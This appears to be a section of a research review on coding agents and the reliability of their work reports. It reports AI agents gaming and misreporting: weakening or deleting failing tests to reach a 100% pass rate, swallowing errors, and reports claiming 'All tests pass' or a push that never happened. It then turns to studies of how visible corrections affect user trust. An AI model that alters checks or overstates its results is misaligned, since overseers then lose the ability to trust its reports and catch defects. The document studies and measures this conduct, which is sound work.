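An error in the trace is still a good reason to distrust the answer. On the school problems without planted errors, wrong reasoning led to a wrong answer about nine times out of ten or more. A trace with no visible error is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because it may omit part of what produced that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* likewise recommends using traces more to discount unreliable answers than to certify correct ones.

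When the answer depends on a tool, the reviewer also needs the tool's raw output. If the answer contains a different number, the model may have replaced the tool's value, and the reviewer should find out which is right. Even if the numbers match, the tool could be wrong. A reviewer of the revenue report would have found 32,000 in both the trace and the answer, and could have caught the mistake only by checking how many rows the original file contained.

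## What coding agents repair and what their reports leave out

A coding agent, which edits a program's files and runs commands, often detects a fault through a failing test. A test is a short program that runs part of the software and checks that the result is what the developers expect, for example that a cart with five products shows the number 5. When a test fails, the agent can change the software or the test, and either change can make the test pass.

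A coding agent is right to change a failing test if the test was out of date. But if the software was at fault, the agent has turned a true "fail" into a false "pass". This is especially harmful because the failing test may have been the only sign of the defect.

### Tests that repair themselves

A website test uses locators, such as a button's label or its name in the page's code, to find the buttons it clicks. Developers change these details often, so tests fail even though the site still works. When a locator fails, a self-healing test looks for the button in another way.

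*Beyond LLM-Based Test Automation* (Joseph, 2026) describes a program that repairs web tests using fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules rank ten kinds of locator, which are ways to find an element on a page. The first is the role and name that browsers pass to screen readers, and the last is the visible text. If a saved locator fails, the program discards it, searches the page again for that one element, saves the first locator that works and retries the step. If none works, the test fails and the program takes a screenshot. When Joseph planted an outdated locator, the program replaced it in under a second.

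A self-healing test can hide a regression, a fault in something that used to work. Suppose a new release accidentally removes the name that screen readers announce for the "Add to cart" button, so blind customers can no longer identify it. The saved locator fails, but the program finds the button by its visual style and the test passes. An ordinary test that relied on the name would have failed and drawn attention to the change. The self-healing test records it only as a different entry in the file of saved locators.

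Joseph's program can also change what counts as success. On a simulated iPhone, products the test added to the cart did not always appear on the cart page, which Joseph attributes to how the test browser handles cookies. On that device, the program therefore accepts the "added to cart" confirmation instead of checking the cart, and all 31 tests passed. This avoids a false alarm if Joseph is right about the cookies, but the tests would no longer detect the problem if real iPhone customers had it too.

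Repair tools that use language models have even more freedom. Playwright, a browser-testing tool, comes with a "healer" agent that replays the failing steps and looks for "equivalent elements or flows" (routes through the site). It then suggests a patch and reruns the test until the test passes or the agent reaches a limit. If the checkout button is broken but customers can still reach the checkout through a menu, the healer could rewrite the test to use the menu.

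Slack's *Agentic Testing* describes more than 200 automated agent runs, of which only about 20% followed exactly the same sequence of actions. Slack's engineers explain that conventional tests require a specific sequence of steps, while agents check whether the goal was reached. An agent searching for a message may press Enter when clicking a suggestion doesn't work, and never report the broken click. The engineers recommend keeping conventional tests for routine checks and using agents to explore and debug.

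If Playwright's healer concludes that the feature itself is broken, it marks the test as skipped. This is better than a false pass, but many teams look only for failures and could therefore miss the real defects the healer finds. According to UiPath's *Playwright test result states*, that company's test-management product records neither a pass nor a fail for a skipped test, and puts the reason in a log message.

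Telling a regression from an unreliable test is the hard part. Bagar, Khanda and Naqvi (2025) are enthusiastic about automatic repair, but they acknowledge in *Self-Healing Software Systems* that making this distinction often still requires a person.

### Weakened and deleted tests

An agent that can rewrite a whole test can also change what the test checks. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analyzed 300 consecutive reports from a prototype that wrote, ran and repaired tests of a business application over 126 days without human help. In seven of the ten groups of tests, the prototype eventually got every remaining test to pass.

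In one of these seven groups, a test contained the check `expect(value).toBe(5)`. On the fourth repair attempt, the agent replaced it with `expect(value).toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any number except zero and any text that isn't empty, so 4, 500 or "error" would now pass.

In another group, one of two tests kept failing. On the seventh attempt the agent deleted it, and the prototype then reported the group as completed with a 100% pass rate. The figure was accurate because the remaining test passed, but it would have been 50% if the agent had kept the other test and it had failed again. Someone who read only the percentage could not tell that the agent had deleted a test.

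Lee's success rate falls from 70% to 50% when these two groups are left out. He attributes both cases to the feedback the agent received. The agent could see whether a test passed, but it had no reliable account of what the test was supposed to show.

Lee does not show that the application was defective in either case. The deleted test had run into pop-up windows and missing page elements, so the test may have been at fault. After the deletion, later test results could no longer help anyone determine whether the fault was in the test or the application.

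Lee recommends having a person approve any change that weakens a check or reduces the number of tests. A program can easily count tests, but recognizing a weaker check is harder because an agent could replace `toBe(5)` with `toBe(6)`, which is just as strict but may be wrong.

A case study of one prototype can't establish how common this is, but the best large study gives some reassurance. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java projects. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that developers can review before adding it to the shared code. The study compared requests within the same project and adjusted for the size of the change. The odds that a request deleted tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent had taken part as when no agent was detectable, and the odds that it modified existing tests were 0.70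 to 0.76 times as high.

The study covers only requests that developers accepted, so it leaves out any deletions that reviewers caught and rejected. It also doesn't establish which deletions were justified. Developers delete tests for good reasons too, usually because the tested code no longer exists.

Leaving a test alone can also be a mistake. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behavior, because the agents relied on failures to guide their repairs.

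### Code that hides its own errors

Agents can also write software that will conceal faults later. When a program runs into an error, it normally raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. Code "swallows" the error if it catches the exception and carries on as though nothing had happened. It may also substitute a default value, as in this example:

```
try:
    rate = get_exchange_rate("EUR", "USD")
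except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

If the exchange-rate service is down, a customer who owes 1,000 euros gets a bill for 1,000 dollars. The program doesn't crash, and the bill doesn't show that the rate is a placeholder.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, measured how often such patterns occur. He ran a rule-based scanner on 955 files from pull requests attributed to AI agents and on 955 files attributed to people, matched by programming language and file size:

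| What the scanner flagged | AI-attributed files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| All high-severity patterns | 415 | 231 |
| Suppressed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The AI-attributed files had about 40% more suppressed exceptions but slightly fewer fallbacks, the category closest to substituted default data. The evidence supports a difference only in suppressed exceptions.

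Even the first difference is uncertain. The scanner flags patterns in the code's text, and some of those patterns are sensible. A program that can't load a decorative image, for example, should probably carry on without it. Parris matched the files by language and size but not by purpose, so the AI files may have come from programs that handle more errors. In his earlier comparison of 600 files, he found almost no difference in Python, and a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human-written TypeScript.

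Parris suspects that training on human ratings of code is the cause, because raters may penalize a crash more heavily than a plausible wrong result. He has not tested this explanation, which would require comparing models before and after that training.

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied 4,882 pull requests by agents and found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested kind of code. The share of error-handling code that no test ran reached 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. A swallowed error is therefore likely to go unnoticed until a real service fails, unless someone reads the code.

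### The agent's report as the main evidence

Many people who delegate work to an agent read its final message instead of the code. That message lists what the agent changed and whether the tests passed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), which presents a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, agents rarely signal uncertainty, and users typically discover errors only when they inspect the work.

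*Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzes 1,794 runs and finds that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. To find where a task went wrong, a developer therefore needs the run's history as well as the agent's final message.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with the agents' tool calls in 5,851 sessions from the SWE-chat collection. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

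The 9.4% is less bad than it sounds because it mainly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfectly accurate report of that length would have covered only about 7% of the actions. A developer rarely needs to know about every file an agent opened.

The individual cases are more worrying because the agents reported actions or results that the log did not support, rather than just leaving actions out. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it searched the test files for text but never ran a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no push.

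Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly avoid saying how common this is. A model classified 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but when they checked 99 of the harder claims by hand, they agreed with the model on only 56% of them. The model was much too lenient, accepting 67% of these claims when the hand check accepted 36%.

The researchers also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the actions it took. Reports matched the actions when agents followed their plans, but agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, report and log. They compared only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so the result describes a general tendency and can't be used to judge a particular report. It also doesn't show that agents intend to mislead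 anyone.

### How much a reader can learn from a report

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reports give readers the information itself, a better measure than counting actions. The study, CtxGap, used 37 real bugs from open-source Python projects. In each session, the agent investigated the bug without editing anything, wrote a fix, ran tests and reported the results, and then assessed the remaining risks.

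After each of these four stages, a model extracted facts from the full record of the session, such as failures, decisions and risks. It turned a sample of them into questions with reference answers, of which 4,799 were valid. The researchers then gave the same questions to a model that could read only part of the record, and another model call graded its answers:

| What the reader had | Share of task information recovered |
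|---|---|
| The user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 89.0% |
| The full record | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, asked directly | 93.6% |

The reports and the full record differ by 40.7 percentage points. The agents could supply the missing information when asked, as the model with the rigged calculator did, but supervisors won't ask if they don't suspect a problem.

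Giving the reader the terminal display closes 53% of the gap, and adding the complete tool calls and outputs, which the terminal may shorten or collapse, closes another 38%. The reasoning trace accounts for only about 9%. Even when the provider withholds the trace, the software that runs the agent can save the display, tool calls and outputs, so a developer can keep most of the missing information for coding tasks like these.

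One session shows an ordinary silent correction. An agent fixing pytest, a Python testing tool, tried to run the tests without its changes for comparison. It backed up its changes and reverted the files, but a shell error stopped the command before any test ran. The agent restored its changes from the backup and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports gave the final comparison but omitted the failed attempt. The omission probably did no harm, but if the agent had restored only some of the files, a reviewer would have wanted to know that it had reverted them.

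In another session, on the web framework Django, the agent noticed that its fix could cause a server error on sites with certain custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then visited from another device, the site could crash instead of logging them out. The agent left this possible defect in place and did not mention it in its reports, so this is an undisclosed risk rather than a correction. It matters more than the pytest episode because someone could still act on it.

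### Why a successful fix does not close the gap

The reports were not much more informative when the agent had succeeded. Hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed 30 of the 37 bugs by the end. At that point, readers of the reports recovered 57.1% of the information about these 30 tasks and readers of the full record recovered 91.9%, a gap of 34.8 points. Across all 37 tasks, the final gap was 34.5 points.

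This makes sense because the hidden tests check only the finished code, not whether the reports described the failed attempts, the workarounds or the conditions under which the fix might break. The gap persisted even after the researchers asked the agent to assess the remaining risk. It could well be larger in ordinary use, where nobody asks.

Much of the missing information was about events that the reports mentioned without enough detail. Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers had failed to recover. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, one classed 55.4% as mentioned without enough detail and 42.1% as not mentioned, while the other classed 59.2% and 33.7% that way.

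For example, an agent reported that it had used a fake version of psql, a database program, in a test. It had in fact written two scripts, one to record the settings the program received and another to try the connection with and without a password. A reader of the report could tell that a test had taken place but not what it had covered.

Xu and colleagues tested whether more mentions would help. They took 99 facts that reports had mentioned too vaguely and added another mention of each. Recovery changed by −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they added supporting evidence instead, recovery was 18.9 points higher than with the mention alone. A reviewer who reads "I also tested the database connection" knows there is something to ask about, but still needs to know which settings the agent tried and what happened.

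The size of that improvement is less certain because the researchers could see the reference answers when they chose the evidence, and some of the added text overlapped with those answers. This problem doesn't affect the null result for bare mentions.

### Must a report leave most of this out?

One could reply that a report has to be selective, since repeating the log would make it useless and a developer who wanted every detail could read the log itself. On this view, a recovery rate of 52.0% might even be a sign of good judgment, if the missing 48% is trivial.

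The gap is only slightly smaller for facts that matter to a decision, though it should be much smaller if agents were selecting well what to report. Xu and colleagues had two models label 200 of the questions as relevant or irrelevant to a supervisor's decisions, without seeing how well readers had answered them. On the 125 scored questions that both models labeled relevant, readers recovered 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record, a gap of 36.1 points compared with 40.7 overall.

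This is good but not conclusive evidence against the reply. No person judged what was relevant, and the models applied the label broadly. One labeled 151 questions relevant, and few supervisors would want three-quarters of such facts in a report. A stricter definition might produce a smaller gap. The study also did not include human readers, so it does not show what developers would do with the missing facts.

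Another experiment tested whether length was the obstacle. A model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, and recovery rose by 8.3 points. Reports can therefore include more useful information without getting longer, but the improvement was modest. Instructing the model to concentrate on the kinds of facts that reports usually omit produced no detectable further improvement.

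Longer reports could convey much more if agents included the right information. Xu and colleagues appended different summaries to the original reports and measured the recovery of facts that a reader could not infer from other information. An ordinary summary raised recovery only from 1.7% to 3.1%, while one directed at the categories that reports usually omit raised it to 60.2%. The directed summary was also more than three times as long as the ordinary one. The omissions are therefore partly due to brevity, but agents also choose poorly what to include in the space they have.

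In an exploratory test, a model acting as supervisor changed its next instruction more often when given a fact the reports had left out than when given a fact it already had. The difference was 18.9 points, but there was only limited evidence that the new instructions used the specific fact.

The main result seems fairly robust for the kind of task studied. When the researchers rebuilt the whole measurement with a different model, DeepSeek, they found a gap of 39.8 points. When they used three programs for running agents on 12 shared tasks, the gaps ranged from 39.0 to 49.0 points. The 37 main tasks were not a random sample and included relatively few of the hardest ones, but the gap was 43.8 points on a larger set of 76 tasks.

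### Claims that the record does not support

CtxGap measures what a reader can't learn from a report, but a report can also contain wrong statements. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%). Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

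A claim is "unfaithful" here if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. The term does not mean that the agent lied, and an unsupported claim may turn out to be true. Yang and colleagues also did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test. Even so, more than a third of the reports contained a claim that a reviewer should not have accepted on the agent's word.

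To find out what kinds of errors occur, they analyzed a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the problem:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit and promised complete results, but the search screen still requested only 100. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
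| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent presented a guess about why an audio player was silent as the established cause. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new version was running well, on the basis of a check of the old version. |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They describe only the errors that users noticed. Overstated success may be so common partly because users discover it easily when they try the product and it doesn't work, while a wrong explanation for a successful repair could go unchallenged for years.

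The agents had often done real work before making these claims. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a repository that the pull request didn't use, so the pull request was unchanged. A reviewer who checked only the test results would have missed the error.

In another case, the agent ran a code checker called Biome but filtered the output to show only lines containing "Checked". It saw only a summary line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and it reported "All clean." Later validation found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary line alongside error messages, which the filter would have removed. This is masking on a small scale, and the saved output would help a reviewer only if it included the lines the filter had removed.

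Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.29 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of model and tool time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few very long cases raised the averages. These times exclude waits for the user's next message, so they don't measure how much of their own time users spent on the problem. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions, though some of that dissatisfaction was probably about the broken software and not the report.

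These are also only the consequences of claims that somebody challenged. If nobody does, a later agent may read the report and continue from it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes how a coding agent that doesn't notice an error bases all its later work on it. Having another agent review the work may not help much, because the same study found that reviewing agents could barely tell correct work from incorrect work.

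### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues had more success with a narrower task. Their program, FaithDetector, gives a model the agent's report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record and returns a judgment with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the four categories so, for example, it checks whether a result belongs to the version the agent named.

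They compared it with the same model, GPT-6 Astra, given the same material and a simple request to find unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the results were:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it caught (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were right (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score:

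F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, which are easier to recognize. Macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 93.06%. The first two rows of the table matter more to a developer. They show that FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and that about one in eleven of the claims it flagged as unfaithful was faithful.

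In one false alarm, FaithDetector rejected an agent's claim that installing some packages had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterward. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file had not existed before and the installation normally creates it. A checker this strict could push agents to confirm things needlessly.

Yang and colleagues tested on separate reports, but these came from the same collection of sessions they had used to develop the categories. The sessions are from public projects whose developers had agreed to share them. The researchers have not tested FaithDetector in private company projects, or tested whether its warnings lead developers to make better decisions.

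### Omissions and false claims need different checks

FaithDetector checks whether the record supports what the agent claimed, so it can't flag an event that the agent never mentioned. A report that consists only of "I updated the login page" could pass even if the agent had also deleted a failing test. CtxGap instead starts with facts in the record and checks whether a reader can recover them from the report.

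The distinction matters most if developers train agents to write better reports. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims favors omission, because an agent can avoid errors by claiming less. They suggest scoring overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work, while keeping the credit for the work itself the same.

In one case, an agent reported that it had added an explanatory tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. If the agent withdrew the whole claim, it would remove the error, but the developer would not learn which tooltips were finished. An accurate correction would list the finished places and name the button that still needed its tooltip.

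## How shown and hidden corrections affect trust and checking

If a coding agent reported every test it had deleted and every command it had repeated, the developer might check the work more carefully, or might mistake a good agent for a bad one and stop using it. Experiments on trust and checking give partial evidence about which is more likely, but none seems to have tested silent correction directly.

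### Trust, reliance and error detection

Trust is how strongly someone believes that a tool's results are right. Reliance is acting on those results, such as paying the amount the tool read from an invoice. Error detection is how many of the wrong results the person catches.

People's trust in a tool may not predict whether they use it, check its output or notice its errors. An accountant who distrusts an invoice reader may use it anyway because 300 invoices are due on Friday. A colleague who trusts it may check every invoice because the company requires it. Either could check an invoice and still not notice that two lines are missing.

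A measure of error detection also has to include false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 results are wrong. A reviewer who rejects half the results at random will catch two or three errors but will also reject about 47 good results. A warning that only makes people more suspicious can therefore lead them to catch more errors without making them any better at recognizing one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of how people deal with wrong answers from AI. Nearly all measured how much people relied on the answers, but few measured whether people doubted them or tried to check them. So when people rely less on a wrong answer, it's often unclear whether they noticed anything wrong with it.

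*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that earlier research has not directly tested whether people who trust a tool more check it less when the tool is an everyday chatbot, where a user can look up a fact in seconds and may do so out of habit. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that many reported checks such as comparing AI output with other online sources. A survey like this can't show how many mistakes they find.

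### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that people who see corrections will lose trust in a reliable tool. The other is that their trust will come to match the tool's actual reliability.

The earlier worked example of 10,000 outputs shows why either could happen. A user notified of every correction might add the 450 corrected faults to the 50 visible ones and conclude that the tool is wrong 5% of the time, when only 0.68% of the final results are bad. If the corrections were hidden, the same user would estimate 0.5%, which is much closer.

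However, 5% is the right estimate of how often the model makes a fault before correction. A developer who wants to use the model without the corrector needs that figure, while someone deciding whether to pay an invoice needs the error rate of the final results. The same notice could therefore inform the developer and mislead the person with the invoice.

Older research on automation offers some support for each prediction. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make errors. People may then prefer human judgment even when the algorithm performs well. They also cite Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), who reported that feedback about a system's limitations and the nature of its errors helped people avoid both relying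 on it too much and abandoning it.

These findings are compatible. Seeing an error may lower trust too much, while explaining when and why errors occur may help people judge how much the error matters. If so, the effect of disclosing a correction would depend heavily on what the notice contains.

### An adviser's error, corrected in view

The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes fairly close to comparing a shown correction with a hidden one. They had 157 people take the role of a student planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. Participants followed the conversation in screenshots and could not check the advice themselves.

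In half the conditions, the student chose valid courses and no problems arose. In the other half, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake using a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

When the adviser worked alone, participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 84.6 out of 100 if there had been no error and 63.9 if there had been a corrected one. When the adviser consulted the AI, the ratings were 83.3 and 67.3. Participants who had seen an error were also less willing to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

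| Who checked the schedule | No error | Corrected error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| The AI, when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| The AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The loss looks smaller when the AI was involved, but the differences between the three rows were not statistically significant. Each condition had only 22 to 29 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

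Participants rated an AI assistant that had caught the adviser's mistake no higher than one that had found nothing to correct. After an error, they rated the adviser and assistant as a team somewhat lower on two of three questions, even though the team had produced a valid schedule.

The error-free condition resembles a hidden correction. If software had repaired the adviser's mistake before the participant saw it, the participant could have seen much the same smooth conversation and valid result. On this reading, hiding the correction would have preserved about 20 points of trust in the adviser who worked alone.

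The resemblance isn't perfect. A student who had asked for an invalid course and received a different one might have noticed the change. More importantly, a person made the errors, and people may judge a human adviser who misses a rule differently from a program that drops a bracket. The AI was also always right, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to wrong corrections.

The experiment also doesn't show which prediction is right, because the adviser's true reliability is unknown. Participants who lowered their ratings may have overreacted to a harmless mistake, but the adviser had missed an invalid course, which is a fair reason to expect more mistakes. In the error-free condition, the student never chose an invalid course, so participants gave the rating of 84.6 without seeing whether the adviser would catch one. Users who see only corrected results may likewise trust a tool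 they haven't seen tested.

### Typing errors

Visible corrections can also improve people's opinion of whoever makes them. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, studied customer service agents who mistyped a word in a chat and then corrected it. In one experiment, participants imagined a problem with their phone company and saw a screenshot of the agent's greeting. They expected the agent to be more helpful if the agent had written "esle" and corrected it to "else" (5.12 out of 7) than if the greeting had no error (4.02). They also thought the agent who made the correction was much more likely to be human.

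A customer would see the same error-free greeting if software had silently fixed the typo, so the comparison is close to one between showing and hiding a form repair. Showing the repair did better in this case. But in a live chat with 385 people, the difference in helpfulness was small and not statistically significant (4.91 against 4.70), although the agent again seemed more human.

The contrast with the course adviser makes sense because a typo is weak evidence of whether an agent can solve a billing problem, while missing an invalid course bears directly on an adviser's competence. The studies also measured different things. Bluvstein and colleagues asked about humanness and helpfulness, and much of the benefit seems to have come from customers believing they were talking to a person. A missing JSON bracket is not a familiar human slip, so it probably wouldn't appeal to users in the same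 way.

### Does it matter who makes the correction?

In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly bot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how much they believed it, chatted a little more and then received a correction from either Drew, a web page or an expert bot called Dr. Kerry.

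| Who corrected Drew | Trust in Drew (of 7) | Drew's expertise (of 7) | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but Drew kept more trust when it made the correction itself, which some participants took as a sign of honesty. In the other groups, some participants came to see Drew's earlier friendliness as a way of covering up a lie.

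Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to the bot's credibility, which goes further than their data support. They had no group in which Drew made no error, so Drew may still have lost some trust when it corrected itself, just less of it. The reported test statistics also correspond to 102 participants, not 120.

The experiment varied who corrected the error, but every group saw a correction, so it did not test the effect of hiding one. Participants also read the false statement, and many believed it, before learning it was wrong. In a typical silent correction, the user never sees the faulty version. A notice would then reveal an error that had not yet misled anyone, which might reduce trust in the tool less, or might seem needlessly worrying.

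Still, the result suggests a hypothesis worth testing, that people might lose less trust in a model when it writes "I first calculated this wrongly and have fixed it" than when a gateway reports that it corrected the model, even if both messages describe the same change.

Researchers studied similar questions in voice assistants before language models became common. In *My Bad! Repairing Intelligent Voice Assistant Errors Improves Interaction*, Cuadra, Li and colleagues (2021) had 101 people give Alexa four tasks. In some conditions the researchers made Alexa get a request wrong, such as by playing heavy metal when someone asked for relaxing music, and in some they had it then ask whether it had made a mistake.

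People's opinion of Alexa improved greatly when it offered a repair after a real mistake, but could fall, by a smaller amount, when it offered one and nothing was wrong. Repair software would run the same risk if it announced a fix to output that was already correct.

The loss of trust may also be temporary. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, interviewed 12 users, collected 199 examples of failures and surveyed people about a selection of them. People often stopped using the assistant for the task that had failed, but soon went back to using it for that task. Simple tasks such as playing music helped rebuild their trust. A single rating taken minutes after an error, as in the experiments with the course adviser and Drew, could therefore exaggerate how much showing a correction reduces trust in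 the long term.

### Visible failures as a reason to check

A visible fault gives people a reason to look more closely, and a silent correction removes that reason. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether this matters. Its 36 participants each had six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks.

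Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail, but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero. Across all the tasks, there were 35 cases in which participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

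This is a reason to doubt that surveys of checking are a good measure of error detection, because nearly everyone here could truthfully have answered that they checked the agent's work.

A recent visible failure may have helped participants catch silent defects. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the second figure comes from six people, so it is at most a hint that vigilance fades after a single success. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) than on those that came before one (39%).

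After three tasks, participants also learned which of their solutions had been right. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, but their average confidence hardly changed (4.09 against 4.17). Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but if the feedback caused it, an experiment that measured only attitudes would have missed the benefit.

A failed check is a stronger signal than a notice that the software has found and fixed a fault. The participants had to deal with the failure before they could continue, whereas a user could read "1 error corrected" as reassurance. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

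People may also need confirmation that a tool made a mistake before they trust it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants resisted an assistant's false claims fairly well, even without being told the right answers. But by the final trial they trusted this assistant as much as other participants trusted one that had made true claims. The researchers suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A correction notice could provide that confirmation, since the system itself would be reporting the fault.

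### Finished answers and missed errors

Other studies examine how starting from an AI's answer affects people's ability to detect errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The tasks came from eight datasets and included checking facts, recognizing deceptive replies and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. Sampura Research led the project, with co-authors from institutions including Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

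Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers with short justifications from Sonnet, an Anthropic model. In a third condition, Google's Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. The researchers took the most common answer of three people and compared it with the answer the model gave on its own:

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
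|---|---|---|
| People right where the model alone was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| People right where the model alone was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| People right overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

With Sonnet's help, people were right less often when Sonnet was wrong and more often when it was right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would not have seen that its reviewers had become much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

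The study doesn't establish that the help caused the change, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. "Where the model was wrong" also refers to an answer the model gave separately, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, the separate answers came from models that could search the web, while the models that helped people could not.

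Disclosing a correction by showing the raw output beside the corrected one may do little good unless users also have some evidence for choosing between them. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its candidates was right, people rarely chose the right one. On the deception test, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer did so, far fewer than if they had guessed. The list was in random order and didn't show which answer was Sonnet's top one.

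*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared kinds of supporting information given to people judging AI answers about a document. With an explanation written by a language model, people trusted and accepted the answers more and caught fewer errors. With a tool that supplied information without recommending a decision, they accepted fewer answers but tended to reject too many good ones. Blanchard and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review. Source citations and noticeable inconsistencies were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

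People also seem to check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer reported more trust in it and found fewer errors in its reasoning. This is only a correlation, and the effect could run the other way, since people who miss an error have less reason to disagree. But it fits the rigged calculator case, where the replies gave the answers users would expect.

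Whether people correct an error may also depend on who they think made it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomized experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system had given it. A notice that reads "corrected by AI" might therefore discourage some people from questioning a wrong repair.

### The experiment nobody has run

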